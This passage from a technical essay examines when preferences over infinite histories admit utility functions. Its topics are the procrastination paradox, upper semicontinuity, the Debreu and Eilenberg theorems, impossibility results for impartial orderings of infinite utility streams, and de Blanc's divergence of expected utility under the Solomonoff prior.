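Wyeth and Hutter show what can happen without the condition. In their example, an agent can take action 0 or action 1 at each time step. It is rewarded only the first time it takes action 1, and the reward at time t is 1 − 1/t. First taking action 1 at time 2 yields 0.5, at time 10 it yields 0.9, and at time 1,000 it yields 0.999. The agent should take action 1 at some point, because otherwise it gets nothing, but waiting one more step would always earn it more, so there is no best history and no best policy.

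This function fails upper semicontinuity at the same point as the original button function. As the first action comes later and later, the rewards approach 1, but the limit history has reward 0. If we gave the limit history reward 1 instead, the function would be continuous, and the best plan would be never to act.

The button function has a maximum, which the agent reaches with any history that contains a press. Upper semicontinuity is therefore sufficient for a maximum but not necessary. Without a maximum, an agent can't choose the best policy, but it can choose one that comes close enough. In Wyeth and Hutter's example, the agent could, for example, accept anything within 0.001 of the highest value that can be approached. Acting at time 1,000 or later would meet that standard, so the agent could pick time 1,000.

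### From a best history to a best policy

An agent usually controls only its own actions, while chance and its surroundings determine the rest of the history. The existence of a best history therefore does not guarantee a best policy. Suppose an agent may name any positive whole number n and then receives 1 − 1/n. Although it makes only one choice, on the first day, it has no best policy because it has infinitely many actions to choose from.

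If only finitely many actions and observations are possible each day, we can list all finite sequences of observations. A policy is then an infinite sequence of actions, one for each entry in the list, so the space of policies is compact for the same reason as Cantor space.

We also need expected utility to be upper semicontinuous on this space. Suppose that a sequence of policies converges to a policy π, and hold fixed how every chance event would turn out. If the surroundings respond only to what the agent has already done, the first n days depend on finitely many entries of the policy, so the histories that the policies produce converge to the history that π produces. If U is upper semicontinuous, the utility of π's history is at least the limiting utility of the others. This holds however the chance events turn out, and U has a maximum, so by Fatou's lemma the expected utility of π is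 at least the limiting expected utility of the other policies. Some policy is therefore best.

The argument can fail if the environment responds to what the agent is going to do. Suppose a perfect predictor gives the agent a reward of 1 on the first day if the agent will ever press the button, while a press on day t carries a penalty of 1/t. An agent that presses once, on day t, ends up with 1 − 1/t. Pressing later is always better, even though the reward arrives on the first day and the penalty for a late press approaches zero.

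Wyeth and Hutter modify AIXI, Hutter's theoretical learning agent, by replacing its rewards with a utility function, and prove that a best policy exists for the modified agent. They assume the utility function is continuous, which is a stronger condition than the argument above requires.

### A bonus for living forever

The difference between continuity and upper semicontinuity matters to anyone who thinks an endless life has special value. Let each digit be 1 if a person is alive on that day and 0 otherwise. Suppose a life that ends after n days has utility 1 − 2⁻ⁿ, and an endless life, 111…, has utility b. As n grows, the utilities of the finite lives approach 1 and their sequences converge to 111….

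If b is 1, the function is continuous. If b is 2, it is upper semicontinuous but not continuous, and the endless life is best. If b is 1/2, it is not upper semicontinuous, and no life is best, because every finite life is worse than a longer one and the endless life is worse than most finite lives.

The bonus affects choices between gambles. Suppose the person can choose either two days of life for certain or a gamble with a 60 percent chance of living forever and a 40 percent chance of immediate death. With b = 1, the gamble has an expected utility of 0.6, which is less than the 0.75 for two days. With b = 2, its expected utility rises to 1.2, which is more than the utility of any finite life. A program cannot compute the utility function with b = 2, because a record of a billion days alive fits both an endless life and one that ends the next day. The program can only start with an estimate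 of 2 and lower it if the person dies.

### Moving the answer to the first digit

These verdicts all depend on how we write histories as sequences. Suppose we add a digit to the front of each button history, 1 if the agent ever presses the button and 0 if it never does. The code for 0010… is then 10010…, and the code for 000… is 0000…. We can recover each history by deleting the first digit, so this is a proper encoding. The utility of a history is now the first digit of its code, so a program can compute it by reading that digit, and the function is continuous.

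The paradox remains. The codes of h₁, h₂, h₃, … all begin with 1, so they no longer converge to the code of the history without a press. They converge to 1000…, which is not the code of any history, because its first digit means that a press occurs and the remaining digits mean that none does. A compact set in Cantor space contains the limits of all its convergent sequences, so the set of codes is not compact, and continuity no longer guarantees a maximum. Wyeth and Hutter's reward of 1 − 1/t also becomes continuous on these codes, but there is still no best time to act.

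We could try to restore compactness by admitting all binary sequences, including 1000…. If the utility is still the first digit, the agent is then fully satisfied with 1000…, a world in which nobody ever presses anything. The Solomonoff prior gives that world a fair amount of weight, since a very short program prints it.

No encoding that uses every binary sequence can make the original button function continuous. If the function were continuous, the sequences with utility 0 would form an open set. Every non-empty open set contains a cylinder set, and so infinitely many sequences, but only one history has utility 0.

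An encoding that leaves some sequences unused can make utility continuous and keep the set of codes compact. The code for the history without a press is 0000…, and the code for h₁ is 1000…. For every later history with a single press, the code is a 1 followed by the history whose single press comes one day earlier, so the code for h₂ is a 1 followed by h₁. For histories with two or more presses, the code is a 1 followed by the history itself. The codes are then all the sequences that begin with 1, together with 0000…. This set is compact, and utility is again the first digit. But the codes of h₂, h₃, h₄, … converge to the code of h₁, so histories whose only press comes later and later count as getting closer to the history whose only press is on day 1.

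Re-encoding cannot make the reward of 1 − 1/t continuous, or even upper semicontinuous, on a compact space, because every upper semicontinuous function on such a space has a maximum. Re-encoding changes which histories are close together but not which are better, so this function still has no maximum. The lack of a best option is therefore a property of the preference itself, whereas the discontinuity of the button function depends partly on which histories we count as close.

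Using the daily record makes sense because the agent sees and acts one day at a time. A program that turned the daily record into the code with the extra digit would have to print that digit first. On the record 000… it would have to print 0 after reading some finite number of days, and it would then be wrong about histories in which the first press comes later. So an observer who has only the daily record cannot compute the extra digit. The new encoding makes the utility function easy to compute because it already contains that digit.

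The same is true of a domain with two members, "pressed at some time" and "never pressed". The utility function is trivial, but the agent still has to estimate the probability of each member from what it sees each day.

### Are these preferences legitimate?

Demski gives two arguments for requiring utility functions to be computable, though he rejects the requirement. First, an agent has to use its utility function in calculations, and if it finds good options by trying them out, it has to be able to evaluate each one. Second, it is hard to say what it would mean for an agent that is itself a computation to have preferences that no computation can evaluate. Someone who accepts these arguments can see excluding the procrastination paradox as a success of the requirement.

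Requiring continuity also excludes the St. Petersburg paradox, which Demski considers similar in structure. In that game, someone tosses a coin until it lands heads, and the prize doubles with every toss. If utility doubles with the prize, it has no upper limit, so it can't be continuous on Cantor space, where every continuous function has a maximum.

Demski thinks that anyone who finds the button preference legitimate has a reason to give up the requirement. In his view, an agent never needs to compute the utility of a whole world. It only needs to estimate how good its options are and revise those estimates as it learns more. He therefore prefers a theory that assigns values to propositions. Kosoy, however, doubts that the estimates are always computable when the utility function isn't.

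The preference is easy to state and understand, and a person can act on it by pressing the button today. The convenience of computable preferences is not evidence that everything an agent wants is computable. The agent goes wrong only if it also assumes each day that it will press the button later, so the paradox does not show that the preference is irrational.

The asymmetry of upper semicontinuity is harder to defend. In a universe that runs on the rules of the Game of Life, Kosoy's condition allows an agent to prefer that living things never die out, although no program can compute the corresponding utility function. But if the universe starts without living things, the condition forbids the agent to prefer that they eventually appear, if it doesn't care when. It is hard to see why rationality should permit the first preference and forbid the second. Kosoy could answer that a utility function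 with a very slow discount represents the second preference closely enough for practical purposes. That is true for most choices, but Kosoy would then be conceding that the discounted function is a substitute.

In a later review of Demski's essay, Kosoy makes a more modest case. She asks whether we really need uncomputable utility functions, and distrusts generalisation for its own sake. She would study the simplest nontrivial case first, and she thinks we are far from thoroughly understanding rational agents even in the computable case. This is a sensible order for research, but it gives no reason to think that a preference such as the agent's wish for a press is defective.

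Kosoy's best argument for the restriction comes from the discussion of her own essay. Wei Dai asks there how a powerful AI should decide whether to put resources into searching for a fast way to solve NP-complete problems, a large family of problems, many of them about scheduling and routing, for which nobody knows a fast general method. The AI can't tell whether the search would ever succeed. Kosoy replies that it doesn't need to if its utility function is upper semicontinuous. Histories in which the search succeeds later and later converge to the one in which it never does, so after some time T, success is worth too little more than failure to justify the resources spent on the search. The AI only has to determine whether the search would succeed before T, which a program can in principle do by running the search for that long. If an agent values success equally whenever it comes, there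 is no such T, and the agent has to decide without knowing whether the search would ever succeed.

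## When can an ordering of worlds be expressed as numbers?

The wish for at least one button press has a utility function, but not a continuous one. Some complete and transitive orderings of infinitely many worlds have no utility function at all, even if the only requirement is that better worlds get higher numbers.

### Forests and paintings

Suppose that the shares of a world's forests and paintings that survive, each a number between 0 and 1, describe it completely. An agent prefers the world with more surviving forest, however small the difference, and considers the paintings only if the forest shares are equal. For example, it ranks (0.5, 0) above (0.4999, 1). This is a lexicographic ordering, which works like the alphabetical order of words in a dictionary.

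No utility function represents this ordering, and Dean's *Utility Maximization 2* gives a short proof. Suppose u represented it. For each forest share a, the world (a, 1) is better than (a, 0), so there is an interval between the numbers u(a, 0) and u(a, 1). If b is larger than a, then (b, 0) is better than (a, 1), so the interval for b lies entirely above the interval for a. No two intervals overlap, and each contains a fraction, so each forest share would have a fraction of its own. That is impossible, because we can put all the fractions in one list but not all the numbers between 0 and 1.

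This agent must violate at least one of the four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, however it ranks lotteries. If it satisfied all four, the theorem would give it a utility function on sure outcomes, which it cannot have.

If the two shares could only be fractions, there would be a utility function. We could list the worlds as w₁, w₂, w₃, … and define u(x) as the sum of 2⁻ⁿ over every n for which wₙ is worse than x. If x is better than y, every world worse than y is also worse than x, so u(x) includes every term in u(y). It also includes the term for y, which u(y) does not, so u(x) is larger. The same formula works for any complete and transitive ordering of a countable set.

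Breaking ties is not in itself the problem. The dictionary ordering of binary sequences may have to go through any number of ties before it reaches a difference, and yet the function

u(x) = 2x₁/3 + 2x₂/9 + 2x₃/27 + …

represents it. If x and y first differ at place n, the one with the 1 gains 2/3ⁿ there, and all later places together can contribute at most 1/3ⁿ.

A jump in an ordering is a pair of worlds, one better than the other, with no world strictly between them. In the dictionary ordering, 0111… and 1000… form a jump. The two worlds in any jump start with the same finite string, then continue with 0111… in one and 1000… in the other, so there are only countably many jumps. If the paintings in the other example either all survive or all perish, there are uncountably many jumps, one from (a, 0) to (a, 1) for every forest share a. If any share of the paintings can survive, there are no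 jumps, but each forest share has its own range of worlds, and no countable set of worlds has a member in every range.

These are the only two obstacles. The order topology is the smallest topology in which, for every world x, the set of worlds better than x and the set of worlds worse than x are both open. A topology is separable if some countable set has a member in every non-empty open set. Bosi and Zuanon (2020), in *Topologies for the Continuous Representability of All Continuous Total Preorders*, recall from earlier work that a complete and transitive ordering has a utility function if and only if its order topology is separable and the ordering has only countably many jumps.

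### The theorems of Eilenberg and Debreu

It is often easier to start with a topology on the worlds and check whether the ordering is continuous. An ordering is continuous if, for every world x, the set of worlds better than x and the set of worlds worse than x are both open. The ordering of forests and paintings is not continuous under the usual distance between points in a square. The worlds (0.5 + 1/n, 0) are all better than (0.5, 1), but they converge to (0.5, 0), which is worse.

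Any ordering with a continuous utility function is continuous. The mathematician Samuel Eilenberg (in 1941) and the economist Gérard Debreu (in 1954) each proved a converse for complete and transitive orderings:

- Eilenberg's theorem: if the topology is connected and separable, every continuous ordering has a continuous utility function.
- Debreu's theorem: if the topology is second countable, every continuous ordering has a continuous utility function. (Second countable means that there is one countable list of open sets from which we can form every open set by taking unions.)

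For Debreu's theorem, let B₁, B₂, B₃, … be the listed open sets. Define u(x) as the sum of 2⁻ⁿ over every n for which all worlds in Bₙ are worse than x. A better world never gets a lower number. Suppose x is strictly better than y. The worlds worse than x form an open set that contains y, so some Bₙ contains y and lies inside that set. This Bₙ counts towards u(x) but not towards u(y), because y is not worse than itself. So u(x) is larger than u(y).

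Eilenberg's conditions lead to a similar formula. Suppose x is better than y and no world lies strictly between them. Then every world is either worse than x or better than y, but not both, so these two open sets split the space. A connected space cannot be split this way, so some world lies between x and y. The worlds between them form a non-empty open set, which contains a member of the countable set that separability provides. We can therefore list the members of this countable set and use the formula for countable sets.

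The function from either construction may be discontinuous even when the ordering is continuous. For the agent in the button universe who wants the button pressed as soon as possible, we could assign 1 + 1/n to a first press on day n and 0 to the history without a press. As the first press comes later, the histories converge to the one without a press and their values approach 1, but the history without a press has value 0. Replacing 1 + 1/n with 1/n preserves the ordering and makes the function continuous, so the discontinuity came from our choice of numbers.

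Debreu's gap lemma shows that we can renumber any set of real numbers, without changing its order, so that both ends of every remaining gap belong to the set. A gap here is a longest interval of positive length that contains no member of the set but has members on both sides. In the example, the values had a gap from 0 to 1, and 1 was not a value, so we close the gap by moving all the higher values down by 1. A gap whose ends are both values can stay, because it corresponds to a real jump in the ordering.

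Bosi and Herden explain in *The structure of useful topologies* that any continuous ordering that has a utility function also has a continuous utility function. Debreu's original proof had a mistake, which he corrected in 1964, and Beardon gave a new proof in *Debreu's Gap Theorem* (1992).

### Topologies that are too fine

We can make any ordering continuous by choosing a topology with enough open sets. For example, the lexicographic ordering is continuous in its own order topology, and *Continuous Representations of Preferences by Means of Two Continuous Functions* (Bosi and Estevan, 2024) uses it as an example of a continuous ordering without a utility function. Eilenberg's and Debreu's theorems would therefore fail without their conditions on the topology.

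When a distance defines the topology, all continuous, complete and transitive orderings have utility functions exactly if the space is separable. Separability is sufficient by Debreu's theorem, because for metric spaces it is equivalent to second countability. It is also necessary, because Estévez and Hervés proved in 1995 that every non-separable metric space has such an ordering without a utility function. For other topologies, second countability is not always necessary, since Eilenberg's theorem covers some spaces that lack it.

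The result holds because a non-separable metric space contains uncountably many points that are all at least some fixed distance apart. We give each of these points its own small ball and its own level on a scale that has uncountably many levels but only countably many below any given one. Inside each ball, the ranking rises continuously from the bottom of the scale at the edge to the point's level at the centre. Everything outside the balls is at the bottom. Numbers can represent any countable part of the scale but not all of it, because each level would need its own fraction between its number and the next level's number, and there are only countably many fractions.

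Cantor space is second countable because its cylinder sets, one for each finite binary string, can be listed. By Debreu's theorem, every continuous ordering of binary worlds then has a continuous utility function. Requiring a continuous utility function on this domain is therefore exactly as strict as requiring a continuous ordering. Debreu's construction of u uses only half of continuity, namely that the worlds worse than any given world x form an open set, so an ordering with just this property also has a utility function. This property corresponds to Kosoy's condition of upper semicontinuity.

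Every continuous ordering of Cantor space has a utility function. Some discontinuous orderings have one too, such as the one given by the wish for at least one press, but others do not. Suppose an agent compares sequences by the dictionary order of their digits at odd places, and uses the digits at even places only to break ties. No utility function represents this ordering, by the same argument as for forests and paintings, with the odd-place digits in the role of the forests.

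In the discrete topology every ordering is continuous, so continuity does not help guarantee a utility function. We can define that topology on any set by putting all pairs of distinct members at distance 1. If the set is uncountable, the space is not separable, so by Estévez and Hervés's theorem some ordering of it has no utility function. A simpler argument applies to the 2ᶜ arrangements of matter in continuous space-time. There are more of them than real numbers, so an agent that never regards two of them as equally good cannot have a utility function.

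### Preferences that finite evidence can establish

The theorems so far assume that for any two worlds, one is better or they are equally good, even if no one could find out which. Constructive mathematics drops the law of the excluded middle, the principle that every statement is either true or false, and requires any proof that an object exists to give a way of finding it. Prasad (2023) shows in *Expected Utility from a Constructive Viewpoint* that the classical expected-utility theorem fails under these rules, and proves a constructive version.

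Prasad's agent compares lotteries that depend on some fact it can only partly observe. Open sets represent what it can confirm, so a preference holds at a point only if it holds throughout an open set around that point. In the button universe, for example, the agent might compare nothing with a ticket that wins a prize with probability 1/n if the first press comes on day n, and never wins if there is no press. If the button is pressed, the agent can eventually confirm that the ticket is better. In the history 000…, it can never confirm this. It also cannot confirm that the ticket and nothing are equally good, because every finite record without a press leaves open a press the next day. Constructively, the agent is therefore unable to compare the two, rather than indifferent between them, although classically they are equally good in that history.

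The usual proof of the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem needs one lottery that is better than another. If there is no such pair, the agent is indifferent between all lotteries, and a constant utility function represents its preferences. A constructive proof cannot assume that one of these cases holds. Prasad gives an example in which the preferences satisfy his versions of the axioms but no continuous expected-utility function represents them.

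Prasad solves this by adding a condition called minimal comparability. Near every point, the agent must be able to establish either that some lottery is better than another or that it is indifferent between all of them. Continuous utility functions then represent the agent's preferences, and when two lotteries are not comparable, their expected utilities are not comparable either. The functions found near different points may not fit together into a single function, so Prasad needs a slightly stronger condition to obtain one. The condition is sufficient but, unlike the classical axioms, not necessary.

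### Can every position count equally?

An agent may care how much good a world contains without caring where in the world that good is. An infinite sequence can represent a world, with each entry recording how well things go at one position, which can be a time, a place or a person. Economists usually take the positions to be generations and call the sequences utility streams. "Utility" here means the level of welfare in each entry, and the question is how to value the whole sequence.

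Impartiality and the Pareto principle both seem to be modest requirements. Impartiality requires that exchanging the contents of two positions leaves the world equally good. Repeated exchanges can produce any rearrangement of finitely many positions, so these rearrangements must also leave the world equally good. The Pareto principle requires that if no position is worse off in world x than in world y, and at least one is better off, then x is better than y.

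No continuous utility function on Cantor space satisfies both. Consider the worlds with a single good position:

1000…, 0100…, 0010…, …

These worlds are all equally good by impartiality, so they have the same utility c. They are all better than 000… by the Pareto principle, so 000… has a utility below c. But the sequence converges to 000…, just as the histories with ever later button presses did, so a continuous function would have to give 000… the value c.

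The same argument excludes upper semicontinuous functions, and a parallel argument using the worlds with a single bad position (0111…, 1011…, 1101… and so on) excludes lower semicontinuous ones. Every computable utility function is continuous, so none is both impartial between positions and sensitive to each one. Averaging over all sequences with the Solomonoff prior makes the discount milder but does not remove this conflict.

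The argument above relies on the product topology, in which a change at a very distant position counts as small. It fails under the natural alternative, the sup metric, where the distance between two sequences is the largest difference at any position (or the least upper bound of the differences, if there is no largest). A sequence with a single good position is then at distance 1 from 000…, however late that position comes.

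Diamond's *The Evaluation of Infinite Utility Streams* (1965) studied both topologies and gave conditions under which a continuous utility function exists. Debreu's theorem does not apply with the sup metric, because the uncountably many sequences of 0s and 1s are all at distance 1 from each other. A utility function still exists if the levels run from 0 to 1, the ordering is continuous, and raising some positions never makes a world worse while raising every position makes it better. Each sequence is then exactly as good as some constant sequence, such as 0.3, 0.3, 0.3, …, and we can use that constant as its utility.

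Diamond's best-known result is that even in the sup metric, no complete, transitive and continuous ordering satisfies both impartiality and the Pareto principle. We can prove this by comparing two worlds:

a = 1, r₁, r₂, r₃, … and b = 0, r₁, r₂, r₃, …

Here r₁, r₂, r₃, … is a list of all the fractions from 0 to 1. By the Pareto principle, a is better than b. We can change b by raising the four positions in the list with levels 0, 1/4, 1/2 and 3/4 by 1/4 each. Together with the first position, which is still 0, they now have the levels 0, 1/4, 1/2, 3/4 and 1. In a, the same five positions have these levels in a different order. By impartiality, the changed world is exactly as good as a, although it is only 1/4 away from b.

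If we use steps of 1/k instead of 1/4, the changed world is only 1/k away from b, so as k grows, worlds exactly as good as a converge to b. Continuity then implies that b is at least as good as a, which is a contradiction.

This argument needs many levels of welfare. If the only levels are 0 and 1, the sup metric gives the discrete topology, so every ordering is continuous.

### No numbers even without continuity

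In 2003 the economists Kaushik Basu and Tapan Mitra showed that no utility function, continuous or not, satisfies both impartiality and the Pareto principle, even if each position can only be good or bad.

The proof resembles the one about forests and paintings. Suppose each position is labeled with a fraction between 0 and 1, and each fraction is used exactly once. For each real number r between 0 and 1, let x(r) be the world in which exactly the positions with labels below r are good. Let y(r) be the same world with one more good position. By the Pareto principle, y(r) is better than x(r), so a utility function would leave an interval between their values.

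If s is larger than r, infinitely many positions have labels between r and s, and all of them are good in x(s) but not in x(r). Moving the extra good in y(r) to one of these positions gives a world that is as good as y(r), by impartiality. This world is worse than x(s), which is good at all the same positions and infinitely many more. The interval for s therefore lies above the interval for r. There would then be a separate interval for every real number between 0 and 1, which is impossible.

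Lars-Gunnar Svensson nevertheless proved in 1980 that some complete and transitive ordering satisfies both impartiality and the Pareto principle. Zame (2007) sketches the argument in *Can intergenerational equity be operationalized?* World x counts as better than world y if rearranging finitely many positions in x gives a world that is better than y by the Pareto principle. This relation leaves many pairs unranked, but a theorem that Edward Szpilrajn published in 1930 allows us to extend it to a complete ordering that keeps both properties. By Basu and Mitra's result, no utility function represents this ordering.

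### Orderings that nobody can write down

Szpilrajn's theorem relies on the axiom of choice, which states that for any collection of non-empty sets, however large, there is a function that picks one member from each, even if no rule specifies which. Svensson's proof therefore shows that an ordering exists, but not how it ranks particular worlds.

*Ordering infinite utility streams comes at the cost of a non-Ramsey set* (Lauwers 2009) describes another existence proof, which makes the difficulty easier to see. It uses a free ultrafilter, which classifies every set of whole numbers as large or small. A set is large exactly when its complement is small, the overlap of two large sets is large, any set that contains a large set is large, and every finite set is small. The ordering ranks x at least as high as y if, for a large set of numbers n, the first n positions of x contain at least as much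 good as the first n positions of y. This ordering is complete, impartial and sensitive to every position.

The world 1010… is ahead of 0101… by one after an odd number of positions and level with it after an even number. Under this rule, 1010… is therefore better if the set of odd numbers is large, and the two worlds are equally good if the set of even numbers is large. The ideas of impartiality and benefit don't determine which set to call large, and there are infinitely many such questions to settle.

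Zame and Lauwers proved that this kind of arbitrariness is unavoidable. Zame showed that a complete, transitive, impartial ordering that satisfies the Pareto principle cannot be measurable, which means that the pairs of worlds in which the first is at least as good as the second do not form an event.

The idea is clearest with two levels. Suppose that a separate fair coin toss determines each digit of two worlds, x and y, and that "x is better than y" has a well-defined probability. Rearranging finitely many digits of either world doesn't change which is better, so the Hewitt–Savage zero-one law implies that this probability is 0 or 1. By symmetry, "y is better than x" has the same probability. They can't both have probability 1, so both have probability 0. Two random worlds are therefore equally good with probability 1, which implies that some fixed world z is exactly as good as almost every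 random world.

Changing the first digit of a random world gives another fair random sequence, so both worlds are almost certainly as good as z, and hence as good as each other. But one of them has one more good position than the other, so it is better by the Pareto principle. This is a contradiction, so "x is better than y" is not an event.

In 1970 Robert Solovay constructed a model of set theory in which every set of real numbers is measurable. It satisfies the usual axioms, except that dependent choice replaces the stronger axiom of choice. Dependent choice allows an infinite sequence of choices in which each may depend on the one before. This suffices for almost all of classical analysis and formal economics. Zame concludes that these weaker axioms are not enough to prove or refute the existence of a complete impartial ordering that satisfies the Pareto principle, and that nobody can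 explicitly describe one.

Lauwers reaches a similar conclusion for sequences of 0s and 1s, with a weaker Pareto principle that applies only when infinitely many positions are better off. An infinite set of days can divide time into eras, with a new era beginning on each day in the set. In one world only the odd-numbered eras are good, and in the other only the even-numbered ones. A complete ordering has to rank these two worlds for every choice of days. Dropping the first day from the set turns the odd eras into the even ones, and if one world was worse than the other, other deletions of this kind can reverse or restore the ranking. Lauwers shows that every infinite set of days has one infinite subset for which the "odd" world is worse and another for which it is not. A collection that contains some but not all of the infinite subsets of every infinite set is called non-Ramsey, and proving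 that one exists also requires more than dependent choice.

In a correction with the same title as Zame's paper, Greinecker and Nielsen construct an impartial ordering that satisfies the Pareto principle and strictly ranks almost every pair of worlds. This refutes Zame's claim that every impartial relation leaves almost all pairs without a strict ranking. Zame had assumed that if two sets each contain no event of positive probability, neither does their union, which can fail for sets that are not events. His other theorems use that step only for sets assumed to be events, so they still hold, and such an ordering still cannot be described.

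### What can an impartial agent give up?

The least drastic response is to accept an incomplete ordering. Zame lists several criteria. Under the overtaking criterion, x is better than y if

lim inf (x₁ − y₁ + x₂ − y₂ + … + xₙ − yₙ) > 0,

which means that from some point on, the total for x stays ahead of the total for y by at least some fixed positive amount. The long-run average criterion divides the sum by n first. Both are impartial. Overtaking ranks 1000… above 0000…, whereas the long-run average criterion does not rank them, since one good position adds nothing to an infinite average. Neither criterion ranks 1010… against 0101….

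Zame also includes a "patient limit", which ranks x above y if x's discounted sum is higher than y's for every discount factor δ close enough to 1. This criterion ranks 1000… above 0100…, because δ is larger than δ², so it is not strictly impartial.

Even the two impartial criteria fail more seriously on some pairs of worlds. For example, time could be divided into eras, each nine times as long as all the time before it, with the odd eras good in one world and the even eras good in the other. At the end of each era, the world that was good during it is far ahead, so the lead keeps switching. Having no preference between these worlds seems reasonable, but an agent may still have to choose.

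An incomplete ordering cannot have a utility function in the strict sense, since any two numbers are comparable. In *On the Impossibility of Representing Infinite Utility Streams*, Crespo, Núñez and Rincón-Zapatero (2007) prove that no function even agrees with overtaking on every pair that overtaking ranks, however the function orders the other pairs and whatever topology one chooses.

Changing the topology is even less help in getting a utility function. A finer topology can make an impartial ordering continuous, and the discrete topology always does, but Basu and Mitra's proof does not use a topology, so its result holds whichever one is chosen. Other well-known topologies also bring back the conflict with continuity. Shinotsuka's *Equity, continuity, and myopia* considers the Mackey topology, which economists use for models with an infinite future. The only impartial and continuous strict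 preference in that topology is the trivial one, in which no world is better than any other. *On the Possibility of Continuous, Paretian and Egalitarian Evaluation of Infinite Utility* (Suzumura and Shinotsuka, 2003) finds a similar conflict using only a semicontinuity condition and a weak Pareto principle, even for rankings that are neither complete nor transitive.

Weakening the Pareto principle is more promising. *On the Representation and Construction of Equitable Social Welfare Orders* (2020) describes many weaker versions that economists have tried, which differ in how many positions must improve for the whole world to count as better. In *A Social Welfare Function Satisfying Anonymity and Almost Weak Pareto*, Dubey and Laguzzi (2026) settle the previously open case in which all but finitely many positions improve. In the table, no position is ever worse off, and the levels are the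 amounts of welfare a single position can have.

| The world must count as better when the positions that improve are … | Is there an impartial utility function? |
|---|---|
| at least one | no, even with two levels |
| infinitely many | no, even with two levels |
| a share of the first n that returns again and again above some fixed positive fraction | no, even with two levels |
| a share of the first n that eventually stays above some fixed positive fraction | yes, with finitely many levels |
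| a share of the first n that approaches 1 | only with finitely many levels |
| all but finitely many | only if the levels contain no copy of the integers |
| all of them | only if the levels contain no copy of the integers |

A copy of the integers is a set of levels that goes on without end in both directions, such as …, 1/4, 1/3, 1/2, 2/3, 3/4, …. If welfare can take any value between 0 and 1, the levels contain such a set, so no utility function can represent an impartial ordering that satisfies even the weakest principle in the table. Dubey and Laguzzi add that whenever the levels contain a copy of the integers, every impartial ordering that satisfies their principle is non-constructive, meaning that nobody can describe it explicitly. If the levels contain no such copy, there is a utility function that satisfies their principle.

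Their function first ranks worlds by how many positions are at the lowest level, with fewer being better. It breaks ties by counting the positions at the next level up, and so on, until it reaches a level with infinitely many positions. With two levels, it ranks worlds as 1/(1 + k) does, where k is the number of bad positions, and puts all worlds with infinitely many bad positions at the bottom. It seems a serious drawback for a utility function that it therefore treats 1010… as no better than 0000…, although half of all positions are good in the first and none are in the second.

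The function stays the same under every rearrangement, including those that move infinitely many positions. This matters when the positions are places or people, which have no natural order, because overtaking depends on the order of the positions. The full Pareto principle conflicts with this stronger impartiality even when the ordering is incomplete. The worlds 0101… and 1101… each have infinitely many good and infinitely many bad positions, so one is a rearrangement of the other and impartiality makes them equally good, but the second is better by the Pareto principle.

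The remaining option is to give the positions unequal weights. If the weights w₁, w₂, w₃, … are positive and have a finite sum, the function

u(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃ + …

is continuous on Cantor space and satisfies the full Pareto principle. It is also computable if a program can compute the weights and bound the sum of those that remain after any given position. But the weights must approach zero, so some positions count for more than others. In 1928 the philosopher and economist Frank Ramsey rejected such discounting as "ethically indefensible", and the philosopher Henry Sidgwick had already held that the time at which someone lives cannot affect the value of their happiness.

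Sometimes the unequal weights represent uncertainty rather than favouritism. Suppose the world begins with one day and, after each day, has a 90 percent chance of continuing for another. An agent that values a world by its number of good days will, in advance, value a good day on day n at 0.9ⁿ⁻¹, the probability that day n will happen. The agent gives equal weight to every day that occurs. This interpretation works only if the agent is certain that the world will end, since an endless history can contain infinitely many good days.

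If an agent gives endless worlds a positive probability and wants a utility function that responds to every position, unequal weights are its best option. It can make the weights equal over the first billion positions, or any other finite number, and then let them fall as slowly as it likes, provided their sum stays finite.

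## When does expected utility over all possible worlds have a value?

If every position in a world has a value between 0 and 1 and the weights on positions have a finite sum, the weighted total never exceeds that sum, so an agent can average it over any collection of worlds. Many natural utility functions are unbounded, and their average over all worlds can be infinite or undefined even when each world's utility is finite. The Solomonoff prior adds a second difficulty because its probabilities sum to less than 1.

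### Infinite and undefined averages

Suppose that a machine in the button universe tosses a fair coin each day and presses the button if the coin lands heads. An agent gives utility 2ⁿ to a history whose first press comes on day n, and 0 to the history without a press. The first press comes on day n with probability 2⁻ⁿ, so the expected utility is

1/2 · 2 + 1/4 · 4 + 1/8 · 8 + … = 1 + 1 + 1 + …,

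which is infinite. This is the St Petersburg gamble with days in place of prizes. As Ord (2025), in *Evaluating the Infinite*, points out, a half chance of playing this gamble also has infinite expected value, and so does the gamble with every utility doubled. Expected utility therefore cannot rank these three options, although the ranking seems obvious.

Now suppose that a first press on an even day is bad, so that the utilities are 2, −4, 8, −16 and so on. The expected utility becomes

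1 − 1 + 1 − 1 + ….

The total is 0 if we group day 1 with day 2, day 3 with day 4, and so on, but it is 1 if we leave day 1 by itself and group day 2 with day 3, day 4 with day 5, and so on. Possible worlds have no order that would settle which grouping is right. The good histories contribute +∞ and the bad ones −∞, so this gamble has no expected utility, not even an infinite one.

### Short programs for distant days

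Even if it never meets such a machine, an agent that uses the Solomonoff prior gives weight to many programs that first press the button on a very late day. A program needs at most about 2 log₂ n bits to specify day n, plus a fixed number for the rest of its instructions. The histories with a first press on day n therefore have a weight of at least 1/(Cn²) for some constant C. They contribute at least 2ⁿ/(Cn²) to the expected utility, which grows without limit as n increases.

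A utility that grows more slowly does not help. Suppose a first press on day n has utility log₂ log₂ n after the first few days. A program can specify the day 2^(2^(2^m)) by specifying m, so that day has a weight of at least 1/(Cm²) and a utility of 2^m. In general, the largest number that a K-digit program can print grows faster with K than any computable function, while the program's weight is 2⁻ᴷ.

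The general theorem is due to de Blanc (2007), in *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions*. In his model, an environment answers each whole number that the agent enters with another whole number. The agent has tried finitely many inputs and is considering a new one. The theorem has three conditions:

- The agent's hypotheses include every computable function that fits the answers so far.
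- Each of these functions has positive probability, and some program can compute a positive lower bound on that probability from the function's number in a list of all programs. The probabilities themselves need not be computable.
- The agent's utility function on answers is at least as large, in absolute value, as some unbounded computable function.

Under these conditions, the expected utility of the new input does not converge. Expected utility always converges when utilities are bounded, so a computable utility function on answers has an expected value if and only if it is bounded.

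De Blanc's proof uses B(j), the largest answer that any of the first j programs gives to the new input. Like the Busy Beaver numbers, B exceeds every computable function infinitely often. The proof pairs each program with a hypothesis that fits all the known data. For any new input, this hypothesis searches for an answer whose utility is at least as large, in absolute value, as the program's output. One of the first j hypotheses therefore has a utility of at least B(j) in absolute value. The probabilities of these j hypotheses have a computable lower bound, so B(j) exceeds the reciprocal of that bound for infinitely many j. For each such j, some hypothesis contributes at least 1 in absolute value to the expected utility. A sum with infinitely many such terms cannot converge.

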